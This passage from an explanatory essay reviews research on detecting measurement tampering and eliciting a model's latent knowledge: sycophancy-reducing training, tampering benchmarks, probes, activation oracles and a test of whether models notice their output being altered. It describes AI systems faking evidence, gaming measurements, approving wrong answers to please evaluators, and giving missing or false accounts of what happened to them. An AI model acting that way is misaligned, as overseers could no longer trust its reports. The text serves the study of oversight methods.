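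In one experiment, a small Llama model learned from politically slanted articles, each labeled with its slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. In testing, the model received the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. In the other experiment, a small Qwen model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Its feedback came with a description of how easily the evaluator was swayed. In testing, the model received a description of an evaluator who could not be swayed.

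The researchers compared this with training without descriptions and with descriptions that they had shuffled at random.

| Measure | No descriptions | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political answers | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| False-positive rate (approving wrong sums) | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

Correct descriptions helped on average in both experiments, but results varied widely between runs. In the arithmetic test, six of nine runs learned to respond strongly to the description and three kept approving wrong answers. In the political test, the Llama model was even-handed 82.0% of the time before any of this training, although it refused to answer more often, so the method undid only part of the damage from the slanted articles. The grader was an AI model from the same family as the one that wrote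 the articles, and it may have favoured a familiar style.

The arithmetic experiment also gave the model more help than it would get in the vault. Rejecting a wrong sum earned a basic reward of 1, and approving it earned a number *s* between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how easily the evaluator was swayed. Whenever *s* was below 1, the feedback already rewarded the truthful answer more. The model had to extend a pattern it had seen, from somewhat strict evaluators to a completely strict one.

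Neither experiment involved a fact that the evaluator couldn't see. In the corridor, the robot would never have received marks from someone who knew everything there. It might interpret "someone who knows everything there" as intended, or as a person who studies the camera picture very carefully. The ambiguity in the theorem would then remain, as an ambiguity in what the description means. The method could still make the intended meaning more likely, which is worth testing by hiding facts from the evaluator.

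### Looking for signs of tampering inside a model

A robot that sends "The way is clear" may still have an internal state that depends on whether a glass door is there. A neural network turns its input into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can read these with a probe, usually a simple classifier that takes the activations as its input.

Fitting the probe raises the same difficulty as training the system. The network may represent both the truth and what the instruments will show. If the two agree in every example that people can label, the probe may detect either one.

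*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of whether methods could detect measurements that falsely showed an outcome had occurred. Each case had several measurements of one outcome. In a trusted set, the measurements always matched the truth. In an untrusted set, every measurement could be positive even though the outcome had not occurred. A method had to separate these fake positives from real ones without access during training to the truth about any untrusted case.

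| Dataset | Measurements | Example of a fake positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three checks on a simulated vault | The diamond is gone, but the checks still pass | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Three inquiries by an auditor | An AI in the story misses its profit target and fakes the evidence | The best method improved on the baselines but was far from perfect |
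| Text properties | Three questions about an edited text | Other edits produce the features that the questions ask about | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Results of test cases | A faulty program passes its tests | No method improved much on the baselines |

In one example, a program was supposed to add two numbers but doubled the first one instead. It passed both tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

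The researchers first trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried different ways of using the models' activations. One method looked for evidence of tampering by fitting a probe to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted cases in which the measurements disagreed. Disagreement suggests that something interfered with the measurements but only partly succeeded. If successful interference leaves similar traces in the activations, the probe should detect it too.

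This approach uses cases that fail a consistency check to help find cases that wrongly pass it. It depends on tampering sometimes failing and leaving evidence behind. Roger and colleagues list as a limitation that the text and function datasets contained no strong evidence of this kind.

Another method removed from the activations any information that a linear classifier could use to tell whether all the measurements were positive. It then fitted a probe to the trusted cases. The aim was to force the probe to rely on the truth instead. On the vault dataset, this method did best when fake positives were common compared with real ones.

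The main score, AUROC, was the probability that a method ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the stories, a classifier trained on the true labels was close to perfect, but no method without those labels came near it. Some simple methods scored well below 0.5, so the feature they had found tended to rank fake positives above real ones. For the vault, the paper's main text reports that no method came close to the classifier with true labels, but its summary table reports that four did.

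The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters and are now far out of date. Some also struggled with the underlying task. On the same scale, their predictions of individual measurements scored 0.97 for the vault but only 0.77 for program tests. The poor detection of faulty programs may therefore be due as much to the model's limited ability as to the method.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted probes in contexts where the models answered correctly, then applied them in contexts where the models answered wrongly. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the two contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit it.

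This shows that a model can give a wrong answer while retaining the right one, which a probe can sometimes find. But the researchers had tied the errors to a name, which gave each model a clear signal for switching between two sets of answers. A robot that learned its errors from an employee's marks might not separate the two sets as clearly.

### What a probe can establish

Mahran describes what a probe can show about any two situations. Write φ(*s*) for the model's internal state in situation *s* and *p* for the probe. Then

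if *p*(φ(*s*)) ≠ *p*(φ(*s′*)), then φ(*s*) ≠ φ(*s′*).

A difference in the probe's output can only come from a difference in the internal state, but the probe can give the same output for two different states.

Suppose part of the robot's state is two numbers, the distance to an obstacle and the probability that the obstacle is glass. A person at 1.2 metres gives (1.2, 0.05) and a glass door at the same distance gives (1.2, 0.90). A probe that reads only the distance gives 1.2 in both cases. An engineer who concluded that the robot can't tell people from glass would be wrong.

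The engineer could show that a distinction is absent only with a probe that gives a different reading for every state the robot can have. Most probes give the same reading for many states, since they reduce thousands of activations to one number. If more probes fail to find the distinction, it is less likely to exist, but it isn't ruled out. A company can therefore use a probe to show that its robot registered the door, but a negative result is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

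*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes six ways to detect whether a language model is processing a real name or an invented one, ranging from a probe on each layer to the activity of a single neuron. All six are passive measurements, so a positive result shows where the model represents the distinction but not whether the distinction affects its behaviour.

One of the six signals is the size of the numbers that represent the name when it enters the model. These numbers are smaller for unknown names, so the signal exists before the model has computed anything. Likewise, a probe on the robot might detect a door by inferring it from the raw echo still present in the activations, even if the robot's software never made that inference.

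An engineer can test whether the robot uses the signal by changing it and seeing whether the robot's behaviour changes, as researchers did with the written reasoning of driving models. If altering the internal signal for glass makes the robot drive on, the signal probably contributed to the stop. Changing an activation can also disturb other things, so the engineer should compare the effect with that of an equally large change in an unrelated direction.

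To check whether the probe's readings match the truth or the employee's beliefs, the company needs cases in which the two differ. It could fit the probe using people and clear corridors, then test it at glass doors with magnetic switches. A probe that matches the employee's beliefs would indicate a clear way at those doors. The company should keep the test cases out of training. If it rewarded the robot based on the probe's readings, the robot might learn to change them without improving its reports.

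### Internal states in words

A probe detects only the property it was built to detect. For a more flexible approach, *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These oracles could recover information that a model had learned in earlier training, even when it didn't appear in the model's input text.

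An engineer could ask such an oracle why the robot stopped, but the answer would be another explanation, from a second system that can go wrong in its own ways. The oracle might describe the robot's state, or it might guess from the situation what a robot would usually detect. An answer such as "The robot has detected a glass door" would read the same in either case.

Asking the model about itself has a similar weakness. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tested whether 19 language models could detect that someone had changed their output while they were writing it. It measured their internal reaction by surprisal, which is higher when a model gives a lower probability to the words that follow. Surprisal rose after the change in all 19 models.

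Almost none of the models could report what had happened. Most either lost track of the answer or corrected it without saying so. Those that mentioned something odd attributed it to an innocent cause, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Larger models were not clearly better at noticing the change.

Higher surprisal doesn't prove that a model knew about the tampering, because it could register the words as unlikely without representing where they came from. In that case, a wrong explanation might be the model's best guess. Either way, the result is a warning for overseers, because the internal measurement correctly indicated that something unusual had happened, while the model's account of it was usually missing or wrong.

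Engineers can test an oracle with states whose contents they already know. They could give it activations from stops caused by a person, a low battery and a glass door, without telling it which is which. They should also give it only the text and camera pictures the robot received, to see how much it can guess without the activations. If the oracle says that a glass door caused a stop they want to explain, they could replace the activations with those from a drive down a clear corridor and ask again. If it still reports a glass door, its original answer is poor evidence of what the robot detected.
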